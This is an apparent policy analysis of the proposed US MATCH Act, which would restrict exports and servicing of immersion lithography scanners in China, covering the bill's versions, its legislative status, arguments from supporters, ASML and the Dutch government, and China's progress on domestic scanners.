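The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would require a licence to export immersion scanners to anywhere in China or to service them there. Officials would have a policy of refusing these licences. The bill covers all immersion scanners, whatever their overlay, so a model like the NXT:1980i could not be excluded because of a difference of a tenth of a nanometre. It exempts existing plants that foreign companies own and run.

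It defines servicing broadly, as in-person or remote work, including installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands who helped a Chinese fab by phone would be servicing the machine.

The bill is even stricter on SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. It covers all their plants, including those that make older chips, and applies to almost any equipment that uses American technology. The same rules apply to Chinese makers of chip equipment.

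Under the bill, American officials would first try to persuade allies to adopt matching controls. An ally would have 150 days, which the administration could extend once by up to 90 days. If the ally still had no matching controls, the Commerce Department would have to impose American rules on its machines. The bill allows this for any machine with American content or a chip presumed to be made with American technology, software or equipment. A modern scanner would almost certainly qualify.

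The House version has changed more. The bill the U.S. Congress printed in the spring also included a policy of denying licences for servicing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that early revisions relaxed the limits on some etching tools but kept those on immersion scanners.

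In June the bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a milder version as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Senate bill, April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of controlled equipment | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no stated policy of denial |
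| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Even the House text may be strict on servicing. It requires officials to certify every year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean that all allied governments must use one standard, or that servicing must face the same presumption of denial that the previous clause applies to exports.

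### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act is close to a vote as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills on chip exports to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The MATCH Act is one of three such bills, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence bill.

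Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December. Faisal reports that it keeps the 150 days but softens the servicing rule, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than being banned outright. That is similar to the House amendment.

The act will probably become law if it stays in the defence bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers can still take it out, and last year Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to strip a different chip measure from the defence bill.

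If the president signed the bill on 20 December, the date by which negotiators want to finish, the 150 days would end on 19 May 2027. With the Senate bill's full extension, they would end on 17 August. To meet the first deadline, the Dutch government would have to move faster than it did in 2023, when its order took 177 days from announcement to effect.

Such a long warning could cause another rush to buy. At the recent pace, Chinese fabs would receive 33 to 37 more immersion scanners in 150 days, and more than 50 in 240 days. Even 33 would be more than SMIC needs to double its 7nm-class capacity. The Senate bill requires officials to report what they have done to counter stockpiling only if they want to extend the deadline. The Dutch government could prevent the rush by refusing licences in the meantime, but it opposes the bill.

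### The case for cutting off sales and servicing

Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute argue that if governments only banned sales, China could keep running the scanners it already has indefinitely. They want governments to end servicing for all scanners above a technical threshold, whoever owns them, because a company not on a restricted list could otherwise keep an advanced line running. They would start with diplomacy and extend American jurisdiction only if that failed.

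John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China and an original sponsor of the bill, told MeriTalk that it would put American and allied toolmakers on an equal footing and keep the next decade of growth in chipmaking out of China. His argument is partly about trade, since American companies already work under tighter rules than ASML.

Fedasiuk and Torres acknowledge that ASML would lose revenue, that the Dutch might see the American rules as overreach, and that China would probably retaliate. They think letting China expand its production of advanced chips would be worse. Beijing has already attacked the plan to put three export-control bills into the defence package, as Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

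A full servicing ban would also affect the many Chinese plants that make older chips for the rest of the world. Faisal notes that some observers expect Washington to keep granting licences, because a large fall in Chinese chip production could raise prices worldwide. A licence requirement without a policy of denial may therefore be easier to use than the original ban. American officials could refuse servicing for SMIC's advanced lines and allow it for a plant that makes chips for cars. This approach would share the weakness of every fab-specific control, which is that officials need to know what each machine is used for.

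### Objections from ASML and The Hague

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology, as Zhang reported. Customers who can no longer buy or maintain ASML's scanners would have to use worse Chinese ones, and their orders and feedback would help Chinese toolmakers improve.

The argument is plausible, but ASML has a financial interest in making it whether or not it is true. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened sales at up to $9 billion. Servicing and upgrades for machines already sold brought in about €3.29 billion worldwide in the third quarter, 28 per cent of ASML's revenue, so ASML would keep losing revenue after new sales had stopped.

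The Dutch government objects mainly to American jurisdiction over Dutch companies. Its foreign ministry says each country should set its own export rules and calls extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable". Faisal reports that he will raise it with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

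Jetten adds that lithography is one of the few technologies for which both the United States and China depend on Europe, and that America would not benefit if ASML lost market share. This is a strategic reason for the Netherlands to keep control of the decision, but it doesn't settle whether Dutch officials should continue approving the sales.

The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, is working with the European Commission, Germany and France against the bill. If it passes, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to apply it, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). Under the Senate text, American officials would have little discretion to agree, because the Commerce Department must issue the regulations once the deadline passes.

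### What abandoned machines could teach

The lithographer cited earlier as Graphien opposes the act because, if ASML had to abandon the immersion scanners operating in China, Chinese toolmakers could service them, take them apart and learn from them. @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, estimates that there are about 350 of these scanners, worth more than $25 billion.

The scanners also produce operating data that even the fabs cannot see. ASML uses it to learn how its designs behave and improve the next version. According to @lithos_graphein, a Chinese company with access to this data would learn how ASML develops a scanner and could then build the machines the controls are meant to keep out of China. American export rules on lithography would then permanently lose their purpose.

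The first half of this argument is weaker than the second. Chinese companies own hundreds of these scanners and could take one apart today. They have already modified some, and a single machine would be enough to copy most of the parts. They are presumably deterred by the risk of losing the ASML support they need for their other scanners. A servicing ban would remove that deterrent for all of them at once.

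The data matter more because a toolmaker cannot learn how a scanner ages, or why it drifts, by looking at its parts. But ASML's departure would not by itself give Chinese engineers the data. They would still have to get past whatever protection ASML uses and then interpret measurements designed for ASML's own staff. If they could do that, they could also keep the scanners running better, so the ban would achieve less in the short term as well.

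@lithos_graphein also thinks that selling China some immersion scanners keeps Chinese rivals out of the market. In their view, Nikon's scanners are as good as ASML's but still cannot get into advanced fabs, so a Chinese start-up would have even less chance while ASML's scanners remain available. That fits Nikon's poor sales during China's buying rush. Unlike Nikon, however, Chinese toolmakers now have a government ordering fabs to buy from them.

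The disagreement with the bill's supporters is largely about timing. FDD Action wants to deny China the equipment it needs to compete in AI "from 2027 onward". If the next few years decide that competition, denying China the equipment may be worthwhile even if it speeds up a Chinese scanner that arrives in the 2030s. @lithos_graphein expects the chips China can make with its present machines to become obsolete, so sees no such urgency and proposes restricting other parts of the production process instead.

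A softer American servicing rule that let ASML keep working at most Chinese plants might reduce the danger, because fewer owners would have a reason to open their machines. But the advanced fabs that lost service would have the strongest motive to open theirs, and they employ some of the engineers best able to do it.

### How far Chinese immersion scanners have come

China is testing a domestic immersion scanner, but no public evidence shows that it can replace ASML's. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up, made a scanner on trial at SMIC. The American Enterprise Institute describes an immersion scanner at SMIC that was designed for 28nm chips, but which SMIC is using with multi-patterning for 7nm and possibly 5nm chips.

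The institute presents this test as an example of how Chinese fabs repurpose older equipment they can legally import. But the article it links to is about China's first domestic immersion scanner, so the institute is probably describing the same trial. A Dutch licence requirement could not have stopped SMIC from using a Chinese machine, though it could have limited any foreign parts in that machine.

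A scanner for 28nm is much easier to design than one for 7nm. A 28nm scanner still needs good optics, but 28nm chips need far less multi-patterning, so overlay can be looser. To make 7nm chips in quantity, a Chinese scanner would have to be more accurate than ASML's old NXT:1950i, and fast and reliable enough to run all day. A trial could show that the scanner prints the pattern without showing that it meets these requirements.

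SMEE, the older Chinese scanner maker, has worked on the problem for much longer, but in 2025 China still had no commercially viable immersion scanner. @lithos_graphein says that China's failures in advanced lithography go back nearly two decades and rejects estimates that the country will be able to make the restricted immersion scanners by 2030. The same article names another company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the one that would gain most if ASML had to leave.

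For most equipment, the Senate bill treats China as self-sufficient only if Chinese machines are good enough that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be willing to use them, and Chinese production could meet 75 per cent of demand from China and the other countries the bill targets. At China's present rate of purchases, meeting the second condition would take 60 to 68 immersion scanners a year. Chinese scanner makers, with a machine on trial at one foundry, are far from meeting either condition.

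Chinese suppliers can weaken a servicing ban without building a complete scanner, however, because a company that can make a wafer stage, a sensor or a laser chamber can help keep an ASML machine running even if it could never build the lens. The servicing ban would therefore probably become ineffective years before a ban on new sales did.
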